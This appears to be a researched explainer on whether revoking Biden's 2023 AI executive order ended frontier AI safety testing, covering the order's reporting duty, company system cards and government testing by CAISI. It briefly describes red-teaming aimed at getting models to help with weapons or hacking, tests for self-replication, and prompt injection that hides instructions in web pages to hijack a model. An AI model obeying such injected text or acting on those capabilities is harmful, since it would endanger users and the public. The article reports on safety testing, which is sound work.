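# Did revoking Biden's AI executive order end AI companies' safety testing?

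## What does the claim say, and where did it come from?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after returning to the White House. Most of the order gave work to federal agencies, but one part required the developers of the most powerful AI models to give the government information about those models, including the results of safety tests. Many people took the revocation to mean that the companies stopped testing those models for danger, or that they no longer had to. Those are two different claims, and the news coverage contains at least two more.

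### Testing, reporting and approval

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so a frontier model from 2023 is unremarkable today. Biden's executive order used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. In practice, the two terms cover mostly the same models.

The best-known way companies test these models is red-teaming, in which testers attack or misuse a model on purpose to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. Testers might try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent, or have a model attack a practice computer network to see how far it can break in.

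What happens next depends on the company's safety framework, its written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. When the company releases the model, it usually publishes a system card, which some companies call a "model card", describing the tests, their results and the safeguards. Outsiders, including government bodies, sometimes test a model too. When they do so before the public release, it is usually called pre-deployment evaluation.

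Someone who hears that "AI safety requirements" are gone can't tell from the phrase what exactly has ended. A company may test a model voluntarily or because a law requires it. A law can also require a company to hand over any test results it has without requiring it to run tests. And the official who receives the results may or may not have the power to stop the release.

### What an executive order can do

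An executive order is a written directive from the President, usually addressed to the heads of federal agencies. It has the force of law only if it rests on a power the President already has, either from the Constitution or from Congress, as Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), a Congressional Research Service primer. A President therefore generally needs authority from a statute to impose a duty on private companies.

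A later President can generally revoke any executive order without asking Congress. But revocation withdraws only the President's directive. The statute behind the order remains in force. Agencies' existing rules and guidance also remain in place until someone rescinds them.

The 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act for its demands on AI companies. Congress passed that law in September 1950 to help the Truman administration supply the Korean War, and later presidents have used it for purposes as different as missile production and baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Biden used the President's power under the act to obtain information from businesses. This is less well known than the power to make companies prioritize national defense orders. The act also lets the President offer loans and purchase commitments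 to expand production. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) described Biden's use of the act as a way "to compel companies to share safety test results and other information" once their systems passed a certain threshold.

### From campaign promise to revocation

Soon after Biden signed the order, Trump began signaling on the campaign trail that he would scrap it, Fortune (2024) reported. The promise became party policy in July 2024, when a Republican committee approved the new platform on 8 July and convention delegates adopted it a week later (Ballotpedia, *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*). The platform has two sentences on AI (Republican Party, 2024). The first promises to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" and complains of "Radical Leftwing ideas", and the second offers AI development rooted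 in free speech and human flourishing. Neither mentions safety tests, but reporters covering the platform did. Defense One (2024) wrote that developers of dual-use foundation models had to "share safety test results and other information with the government".

Trump kept the promise on 20 January 2025 with Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", which is mostly a list. By his count in a later White House order, he rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda that day. The AI order is item (ggg) in the Federal Register (2025) text, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal workers and one on sanctions connected with the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump justifies the rescissions with complaints about diversity programs, the border and climate policy, and does not mention AI. He did not explain in the order what the revocation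 would change for AI companies, and little other information was available that day. The new administration did not answer reporters' requests for comment on the repeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Trump explained the revocation three days later, on 23 January, when he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which Counsel Stack's *Definitions* reprints in full. He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under "the revoked Executive Order 14110", and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. He also gave the advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. O'Brien and Parvini noted in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (2025) that he did not say which policies were holding AI back.

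The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), was blunter. It said Biden had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies developing and deploying AI". It did not list the requirements or mention testing, but a reader could reasonably think that Biden had imposed many binding rules on AI developers and that Trump had just removed them.

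The fact sheet also misdated the revocation, crediting it to "today's" order, although that order treats it as already done. A note at the top of Glover's *What You Need to Know About the Biden-Harris Executive Order on AI* (2025) repeats the mistake, giving the date as 23 January. Executive Order 14148 had revoked Biden's order on 20 January, as Trump himself wrote that March in a letter to the Speaker of the House, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

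### How the wording drifted

Almost immediately after the revocation, Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters in *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* that developers of risky AI systems had to "share the results of safety tests with the U.S. government" before releasing them. Shepardson described a requirement to share results, and added that Biden had directed agencies to set standards for that testing. The addition is true to the spirit of the order, but it makes it easy to imagine a government test that every company had to take.

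Two technology sites that credited Reuters described the order's duty to report as a duty to test and report. TechRadar's *Trump revokes AI risk regulation in day one executive order* said that developers "should conduct rigorous safety tests and share the results with the federal government". Neowin, under the heading "Mandatory safety testing", wrote that companies "must conduct rigorous safety tests". Shepardson's story, at least as the Malaysian newspaper The Star ran it, contains neither "conduct" nor "rigorous". The TechRadar and Neowin sentences share a run of fourteen words, so either one site borrowed from the other or both drew on some other summary of the order.

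A company that has to hand over test results presumably has some, so it is easy to assume that the order created the tests. Most readers will not ask whether it created only the duty to hand over the results. Whether the assumption is wrong depends on the text of section 4.2 of the order, which set out that duty.

Other outlets avoided the verb and wrote about "requirements" or "measures" in general. Nover (2025) wrote in *Trump throws out Biden’s AI executive order*, on the news site GZERO, that AI companies "won't need to take certain safety and transparency measures". Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) said the revocation "immediately halts the implementation of key safety and transparency requirements", though its next sentence said more exactly that companies had been sharing test results and other information. The Washington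 Examiner's *Trump cuts Biden AI order in sign of lighter regulatory touch* also described the duty as sharing information, but concluded that "there is no longer a regulatory framework for AI in place". Readers who remember only these broad statements will remember something close to the popular claim.

Some coverage also blurred the order's legal status. Tech.co's *Trump Reverses Biden's AI Safety Law* (2025) called it a law in the headline. The Star's *Trump scraps AI safety oversight* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP, described Biden's policy as "largely voluntary" and said in the same sentence that it "required" companies to share safety assessments. An order can contain both voluntary and mandatory provisions, but the sentence leaves unclear which kind covered the tests.

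Few politicians or campaigners went further than the reporters, at least on the record. In the Center for American Progress' *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*, Nelson, a former White House science adviser under Biden, called the repeal dangerous for the country and the world. But she said the country had lost "transparency regarding the safety testing" of companies' products, which is a complaint about disclosure. On the other side, The Washington Times (2025) quoted an X post by Bob Gourley, a former technology chief at the Defense Intelligence Agency, who celebrated the end of an order that "AI doomers" had worked for and said the country needed to innovate faster. His post does not mention testing. The nearest thing to a prediction about company behavior is a remark that IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributed to unnamed people in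 the field, that the revocation would give companies "permission to push back against AI safety efforts". The explicit claim that AI companies stopped testing is rare in print, though it may well circulate on social media. Readers seem to have inferred it from phrases like "scraps AI safety oversight".

Both sides had reasons to make the order sound important. The White House wanted credit for lifting a heavy burden, and critics wanted the public to see how much protection it had lost. Neither had much to gain from explaining that the dispute was partly about who receives a report.

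The wording became imprecise again in May 2026, when news broke that Trump's White House was considering government review of new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) said Biden's order "had asked developers to perform safety evaluations". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* said it had "instructed AI companies to perform safety testing and share the results". Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, made the opposite error, describing Biden's push for safer AI as "voluntary" without mentioning the compulsory part. Some coverage was more careful. For example, Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, wrote that the companies had to "share certain safety testing results".

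Even specialist reporters have confused companies' own testing with government testing. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), published more than two years after Biden signed the order, carries a correction saying that the order made developers submit the results of their own internal tests, and "not that the government would run independent tests".

### Four statements in one

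Someone who says that Trump's revocation "ended AI safety testing" could mean any of four things. One can be true while another is false, and each needs different evidence.

1. AI companies stopped testing their models. This is a statement about conduct, and no legal text can settle it. The evidence is what the companies did and published before and after January 2025.
2. AI companies are no longer required to test their models. TechRadar's and Neowin's wording implies this one. It needs two checks: whether the 2023 order ever contained such a requirement, and whether any other law contains one now.
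3. AI companies no longer report their test results to the government. Shepardson's wording points here, and so does Nelson's complaint. The order's reporting duty is only part of the answer, because companies can also share results under other laws or by agreement.
4. The government no longer tests AI models itself. Here the question is what became of the US AI Safety Institute, the testing body that the Commerce Department set up under Biden and that the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

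## What did Biden's order require, and what ended when it was revoked?

Section 4.2 of the 2023 order determines whether AI companies ever had a duty to test their models and whether they have since lost a duty to report on them. The full order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long, and the part about developers' own models takes up less than one page.

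### Who had to report, and what

In section 4.2(a), Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require companies to report, rather than ordering the companies to do so himself. The requirement covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models", so a company with a definite plan had to report even if it had not trained anything yet. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to disclose its location and computing power.

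Developers had to give the government three kinds of information "on an ongoing basis":

1. Their training work, under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers.
2. Who owned and held the model's weights, and how they secured them. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model.
3. How any finished model performed in red-teaming, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives, such as fixing the weaknesses that testers found.

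Biden wanted the red-teaming to follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, had not yet written. NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write it. In the meantime, companies had to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four dangers: helping non-state actors get biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

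The legal definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what the model can do, which nobody knows for certain before training it. Section 4.2(b) therefore used the amount of training computation as a stand-in. Until the Secretary set other technical conditions, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

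The order covered computing clusters that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough internal networking. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs are slower, so a month is more realistic.

In Section 4.2(a), Biden set no score that a model had to reach, and he did not make its release depend on a test result or an official's approval. A company that found its model gave real help to would-be bioterrorists had to report that and anything it had done about it, but under the subsection it could still release the model the next day. The common press description of companies sharing results before release is more specific than the subsection, which doesn't mention release.

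### Did a duty to report imply a duty to test?

Some lawyers thought the order required safety testing. In a summary written the week Biden signed it, the law firm Covington wrote that the order "requires red-teaming and the reporting of information" for certain models. If that is right, the revocation abolished a testing requirement, and the popular claim that it ended companies' safety testing is much closer to the truth.

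Some of the order's wording supports this reading. The main clause requires the results of "any developed dual-use foundation model's performance" in red-teaming. The word "any" applies to the model, which suggests that Biden expected results for every finished model. A company with a finished model but no results would have struggled to comply. Biden also wrote in the order's statement of principles that safe AI requires ways to test systems "before they are put to use".

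But in the interim rule, "any" modifies the testing. A company had to report any red-teaming it had conducted, so a company that had conducted none had no red-teaming to report. NIST had to write guidelines that would "enable" developers to run red-team tests. Biden was explicit when he wanted voluntary guidelines to become compulsory. In section 4.3, on critical infrastructure, he told officials to take steps to "mandate" safety guidelines, in whole or in part, but section 4.2 has no such instruction about red-teaming. Even Covington's list of what companies must do included only information they must provide.

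The Defense Production Act supports the same reading. Biden did not say which of the act's powers he was using, but Covington identified the power to investigate and demand records and reports as the most relevant, and the Commerce Department later relied on the same provision. It lets the President obtain information, require people to file reports and keep records, inspect their books and property, and take sworn testimony. It does not mention requiring new experiments. Because the provision is about gathering information, it would be a stretch to argue that the power to require a report includes the power to require whatever work the report needs, and the Commerce Department did not make that argument.

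The later history of the NIST guidance also weakens the claim that the order required testing. By October 2024, NIST and the US AI Safety Institute had published what the Commerce Department called "voluntary" frameworks for managing the risks of generative AI and dual-use foundation models, according to the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). When the department drafted a permanent reporting rule that September, it copied the order's clause on red-team results almost word for word but left out the reference to NIST guidance. Companies would have reported on "relevant" red-teaming, with no federal standard defining the term.

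The better reading is that Biden assumed companies would test their models and ordered them to share the results. The reporting requirement could still have encouraged testing, because few companies would want to tell the government repeatedly that they had not checked whether their model could help someone build a biological weapon. Revoking the order removed that pressure, which is a loss, but a smaller one than losing a legal duty to test would have been.

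### One survey and a draft rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency best known for export controls, was responsible for collecting the reports. It also surveys industries that matter to national defense, and it treated AI as one of them. On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models.

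BIS described the survey that September in a proposed rule, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and called it a "pilot survey" in the accompanying press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). It could be a pilot even though companies had to answer, since BIS was trying out the process. Major AI developers and computing providers had already sent initial responses, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In October, the Commerce Department announced that companies had told it the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed.

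BIS's proposed rule would turn a one-off survey into quarterly reporting. Companies above the thresholds would tell BIS what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, and BIS would reply with detailed questions. BIS kept the order's 10^26 threshold for general-purpose models and left biological models to a separate survey.

Because the Defense Production Act is about military and industrial supply, BIS had to justify the questions in those terms. In the Federal Register, it said that makers of military equipment already used AI models and argued that they would need to build in dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. The government therefore needed to know how many companies were developing such models and whether the models were reliable and secure. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons. Officials could use the answers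 to decide whether to support the industry, and Wilson Sonsini noted that this could mean government funding. BIS did not propose using the answers to license models.

BIS promised to keep all the companies' answers confidential under section 705 of the act, which forbids officials to publish such information unless the President decides that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. The reporting requirement therefore gave journalists, customers and outside researchers no right to see the answers. The transparency that critics of the revocation said was lost was companies' transparency toward officials.

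The Trump White House called Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome". BIS had expected one of them, the quarterly survey, to take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents, and it put the number of companies above the thresholds at "between zero and 15". Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. The estimate may have been low, since agencies have reasons to understate the work their forms require. But even several times as much work would be small for companies that could afford training runs of this size.

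### How the rule would have worked

Suppose a company plans to start a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 1 October, using a new cluster with a peak speed of 2 × 10^20 operations per second. If the run averages 40% of peak speed, it takes about 43 days. Both the model and the cluster exceed their thresholds.

Under BIS's proposed rule, the company would have had to email BIS by 15 April, because the April notification covers everything planned until 15 October. BIS would then send its questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It could describe its plans and its security, but it would have no red-team results because the model would not exist yet. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit them, and seven days to answer any clarifying questions. It would notify BIS again in July and October.

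The training run ends in mid-November. Over the next six weeks, testers find that the model can write working attacks on some widely used software. The company adds safeguards and releases the model on 10 January. Its next notification is due on 15 January, BIS sends questions again, and the company again has 30 days to reply. The government could easily receive the red-team results in mid-February, a month after the model's release, and the company would have complied with the rule throughout.

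If the results alarmed an official, they could ask more questions, but the rule gave BIS no power to recall the model or order the company to run a test it had skipped. If the company then stopped doing large training runs, it would still have to confirm this to BIS for seven more quarters.

### How many models were over the threshold?

At first, perhaps no models exceeded the order's threshold. BIS wrote in the Federal Register in September 2024 that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing a count published in April by the research group Epoch AI. Yet about seven weeks later, the Commerce Department announced that companies had reported their red-team results. If hardly any models exceeded the threshold, it is unclear which models those results covered.

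The two statements can be reconciled in a few ways. BIS sent its survey to companies that were planning large models as well as those that had them, and a company still planning one may have reported tests of its existing, smaller models. Some companies may have told BIS more than they had to. One or two models may also have crossed the threshold after Epoch AI's count. Neither BIS nor the department named the companies or models in these announcements, or described any results, and the public may never learn them because of the confidentiality rules. It is also not known whether any official acted on what the companies reported. The department's statement is good evidence that some reporting took place, but it gives little indication of how much of the industry's testing the government saw.

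BIS predicted in the same Federal Register notice that more companies would cross the threshold over the next few years as the technology advanced. It added that the number might stay limited, because Biden had told the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly. The Secretary could have raised or lowered the threshold.

A company with one very large model or cluster would have had to keep answering BIS's questions, which could cover "other information" about safety. But the threshold was based on how much computation went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Under the proposed rule, a developer that built a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations would not have had to report it to the government unless the developer also had a larger training run or a very large cluster.

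### What stopped and what survived

The reporting requirement ended when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The president was no longer instructing the Commerce Department to collect information from AI developers, and developers no longer had to expect regular demands for their red-team results.

The proposed rule lost its purpose at the same time. The comment period had closed a little over three months earlier, on 11 October 2024, but BIS had not finished the rule. It does not appear to have issued a final version or formally withdrawn the proposal since. A proposed rule binds nobody, so the quarterly reports never began. BIS's only known collection under the requirement was the January 2024 survey.

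The revocation did not erase the reports that companies had already filed, and the act's confidentiality provision still covers them. The voluntary frameworks from NIST and the AI Safety Institute also remained in place, at least at first. It is unclear how much of that guidance stayed the same after the review that Trump ordered three days after the revocation.

The most important power to survive the revocation is the government's power to demand information from companies under the Defense Production Act. BIS's survey authority comes from that act, not from Biden's AI order. The President delegated powers under the act to the Commerce Department in 2012 through Executive Order 13603. BIS still surveys industries. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturing entities about barriers to additive manufacturing,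 or industrial 3D printing. The Trump administration has also been making heavy use of the act's funding powers, most recently for a gas pipeline and power lines, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). A President could use the act to demand red-team results from AI companies again without a new AI law.

That holds only while the act is in force. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them, and the Congressional Research Service does not list the information power among the exceptions. The act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding package, extends it again to 11 December 2026. The package became law in early September,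 according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). A separate bill would extend the act by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), but it was still pending in August. If the act lapses again, no President can use it to demand such reports until Congress revives it.

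## Did AI companies keep testing their models after January 2025?

The largest American AI developers kept testing their models. OpenAI published safety results for a new model eleven days after Trump revoked the 2023 order, and Anthropic was still publishing detailed system cards in November 2026. Some testing became quicker in 2025, and some companies published their results late, but there is little evidence that the revocation caused either change.

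### Testing before the order

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to attack it that month, fourteen months before Biden signed the order. More than 50 experts took part, including specialists in chemistry, nuclear risks, cybersecurity and disinformation, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (March 2023). OpenAI gave them early versions with few safeguards and later ones with safeguards still in development. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, also tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

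Many of the testers told the Financial Times (2023) that OpenAI had assessed the model rigorously. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who studied how the model might help attack military systems, had not expected "quite such a detailed how-to". But she and other testers found that the answers became considerably safer during testing.

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The companies promised to do internal and external red-teaming for major releases and to publish reports that included the results. The promises covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

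*Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), the text of the commitments, lists dangers that deserve "significant attention": biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the effects of giving models tools, self-replication, and social harms such as discrimination. The four dangers in Biden's interim rule, issued three months later, all closely match items on this list, so Biden was mostly asking to see the results of tests that the leading companies had already promised to run.

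Those promises were separate from the order, so Trump did not cancel them by revoking it. The companies had said they intended to keep the promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

### One company before and after

OpenAI published system cards for three products within twelve weeks, one before the revocation and two after it. All three use the same version of its safety framework, so they are easy to compare. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories of danger. Its rules allowed it to release a model only if the rating was medium or lower with safeguards in place.

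| Danger | o1, 5 December 2024 | o3-mini, 31 January 2025 | Deep research, 25 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Cybersecurity | Low | Low | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | Medium |

The weapons and cybersecurity categories match two topics in Biden's interim rule, and model autonomy overlaps with a third, self-replication. Persuasion is a looser match for the remaining topic, influencing events, because that part of the order was about models using software and tools.

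The o3-mini system card is weaker evidence of continued testing than its date suggests. OpenAI (2025) gave outside red-teamers access to a near-final version on 4 January, more than two weeks before the revocation. Their conversations with the model included bioterrorism, hacking and propaganda, but much of this testing probably took place while Biden was still president.

Deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports, is a better test case. OpenAI measured its hacking ability with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find hidden text. OpenAI (2024) had used the same kind of test on o1, which solved 13% of the professional-level challenges. Deep research solved 47% at that level without web access. OpenAI had updated fewer than a tenth of the challenges between the two tests, so the updates can't explain most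 of the difference.

With web access, the score rose to 70%, but OpenAI found that the model had often looked up published solutions. Once it excluded those attempts, browsing made no significant difference. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gave a model the company's first medium cybersecurity rating and announced plans for harder tests, including a realistic practice network.

OpenAI concluded that both o1 and deep research could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. In the deep research card, it added that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, which would mean a high rating. In July 2025, as a precaution, it began treating ChatGPT agent as having reached that level.

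This evidence suggests that OpenAI had not stopped testing. However, it published the deep research card more than three weeks after opening the tool to subscribers on its most expensive plan, so those first customers had to trust that the tool had been tested. OpenAI wrote that it had tested the tool before that first launch and again before offering it more widely.

Anthropic also released a model that February, and its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* includes extensive tests under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company also studied prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack the model reading it.

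### What Anthropic tests in late 2026

Anthropic's recent cards cover more than its early ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic judged that the model could help make known biological or chemical weapons but not new ones. It saw no sign that the model could develop novel hacking capabilities. It also tested how well a version with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, and found this version more capable than the previous Opus model.

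Some of the results are unflattering. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the safeguards used in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A company that wanted only good publicity would probably have left that result out, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic left out others.

On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). For the system card, Anthropic had teams use the model on demanding scientific tasks, including one involving viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants in that task, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working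 days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its threshold for helping to create new weapons.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards in detail, agreed with that decision but not with how Anthropic reached it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he complained that nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed the threshold, and called such judgments "ultimately a function of vibes". This is a serious criticism of voluntary testing, because a company can run many tests, publish most of the numbers and still decide for itself afterward whether they are alarming.

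Google has also continued to publish test results. With Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it released a separate report on dangerous capabilities, including weapons, hacking and manipulation.

### What companies promise to do about bad results

OpenAI kept testing its models after the revocation but narrowed its safety framework. In April 2025, less than three months after the order was revoked, it revised its Preparedness Framework to track three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The revision cut persuasion from the framework's testing, and OpenAI said it would handle that risk through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* was the first under the new version.

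In another change, OpenAI wrote that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promised to announce any such move publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Google DeepMind revised its safety framework twice in 2025. In February, it recommended how strongly developers should protect the weights of dangerous models against theft. In September, it added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tracks, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion, a similar category, from its own list. Both companies operated under the same federal policy, so the revocation alone can't explain why they made opposite changes.

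Anthropic made the biggest change to what happens after a test. Under an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company compared test results with set thresholds and then checked whether its safeguards were good enough. One possible outcome was to "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", which could mean holding a model back or pausing the training of stronger ones.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Most of version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors, but there is no chapter on restricting deployment and scaling. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, according to the changelog in version 3.4. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described updated thresholds for new biological and chemical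 weapons and for the automation of AI research.

Anthropic's autumn system cards show that it still tests its models. But many people who worry about the end of safety testing presumably care about it because it might stop a dangerous release, so losing a promise to pause could matter more to them than losing a few tests.

### Shorter tests and missing reports

The most direct evidence of a decline came from the Financial Times in April 2025. People familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had only days to assess its latest models, compared with months previously. Someone who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

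OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it was striking a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save a lot of time on a fixed set of questions, but it is a less convincing substitute for experts who need weeks to discover what to ask. The system cards can't settle the dispute because they list tests without showing how hard anyone tried to make the model misbehave. OpenAI described its results as a "lower bound" on what its models could do.

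Google was slow to publish safety information about Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made the model available on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. The company said that the first release was experimental and that it had already done safety testing, including red-teaming. That may well be true, but people were using the model before they could read any results. The delay also seems inconsistent with Google's 2023 promise to publish reports on its significant new models.

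xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card in August, so for about six weeks the public had an assurance and no results. This is a worse lapse than Google's, because xAI was presenting Grok 4 as a finished product and one of the best models in the world.

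Studies that compare companies also find large gaps. The online overview *Voluntary Industry Commitments* describes a study that scored companies on 30 indicators of the White House commitments and found average compliance of 53%. OpenAI scored 83% and Anthropic 80%, while Apple, which joined in 2024, scored 13%. These scores depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a low score may reflect secrecy as well as inaction. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found in its July 2025 AI Safety Index that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, out of seven companies, reported substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism.

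These scores are snapshots. They show that practice was uneven in the industry, but not that it was better before January 2025.

### Was the revocation to blame?

In January 2025, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told IAPP that revoking Biden's order would embolden companies to pause adopting safety measures. He said the industry had long argued that it could follow many AI principles voluntarily, and that the country was now "in the middle of a live experiment to see if this is true".

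Some of what followed fits the prediction. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and two large developers released important models before publishing their safety results. The prediction was less accurate about the tests themselves, because the leading companies kept running them and added new ones in some areas.

The experiment also has no control group, and Trump revoked the order on the same day, 20 January 2025, that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model at a much lower price, and it put American companies under pressure to release new models faster. If testing became more hurried that spring, we can't tell from the timing alone which event was responsible, though the Financial Times's sources blamed competition.

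Most of the drop in outside testers' time with OpenAI's models, from about seven months to a few weeks, also happened before the revocation. Testers had GPT-4 from August 2022 to March 2023. OpenAI wrote that they had o1-preview, an early version of o1, from early August to mid-September 2024, and o1 itself from October to early December. Both of the shorter periods fell while Biden's order was in force. The comparison is rough, because o1 was not as big a departure from its predecessors as GPT-4 and OpenAI had more practice by then.

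Still, the reporting requirement had put mild pressure on companies to test, and the revocation removed it. Companies could also see that the new administration considered such reporting a burden. An executive deciding whether to give testers another two weeks might have taken this into account. No public document shows that anyone did, but companies rarely write such reasons down, so it remains possible.

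Grok 4 is probably the clearest case where keeping the order could have made a difference. If xAI had trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, it would have had to report any red-team results to the government. Officials might then have noticed gaps and asked about them. But xAI could still have launched Grok 4 without a system card, since the order did not require companies to publish anything.

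## Who outside the companies tests frontier models or sees the results now?

The US government kept testing frontier models after Trump revoked the 2023 order, because the testing relied on voluntary agreements with the companies that were separate from the order's reporting requirement. By late 2026 the government's testing body had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its findings. But California and the European Union had laws in force that went further than Biden's order in some respects, and two of the largest companies had given outside evaluators access.

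### Testing by agreement

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a small unit of NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the companies would give NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. Unlike BIS, the institute got the models themselves, but only because the companies agreed. The agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for making the results public.

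The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety". CAISI then renegotiated the two agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, it announced further agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The total seems to include tests of models already on the market, so we can't tell how often the government saw a model before the public did.

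Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, because testers learn little about a model's capabilities when it refuses to answer. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. This testing is much closer to what people probably imagine as "government safety testing" than anything in section 4.2 of the 2023 order, and it was still going on more than fifteen months after the order was revoked.

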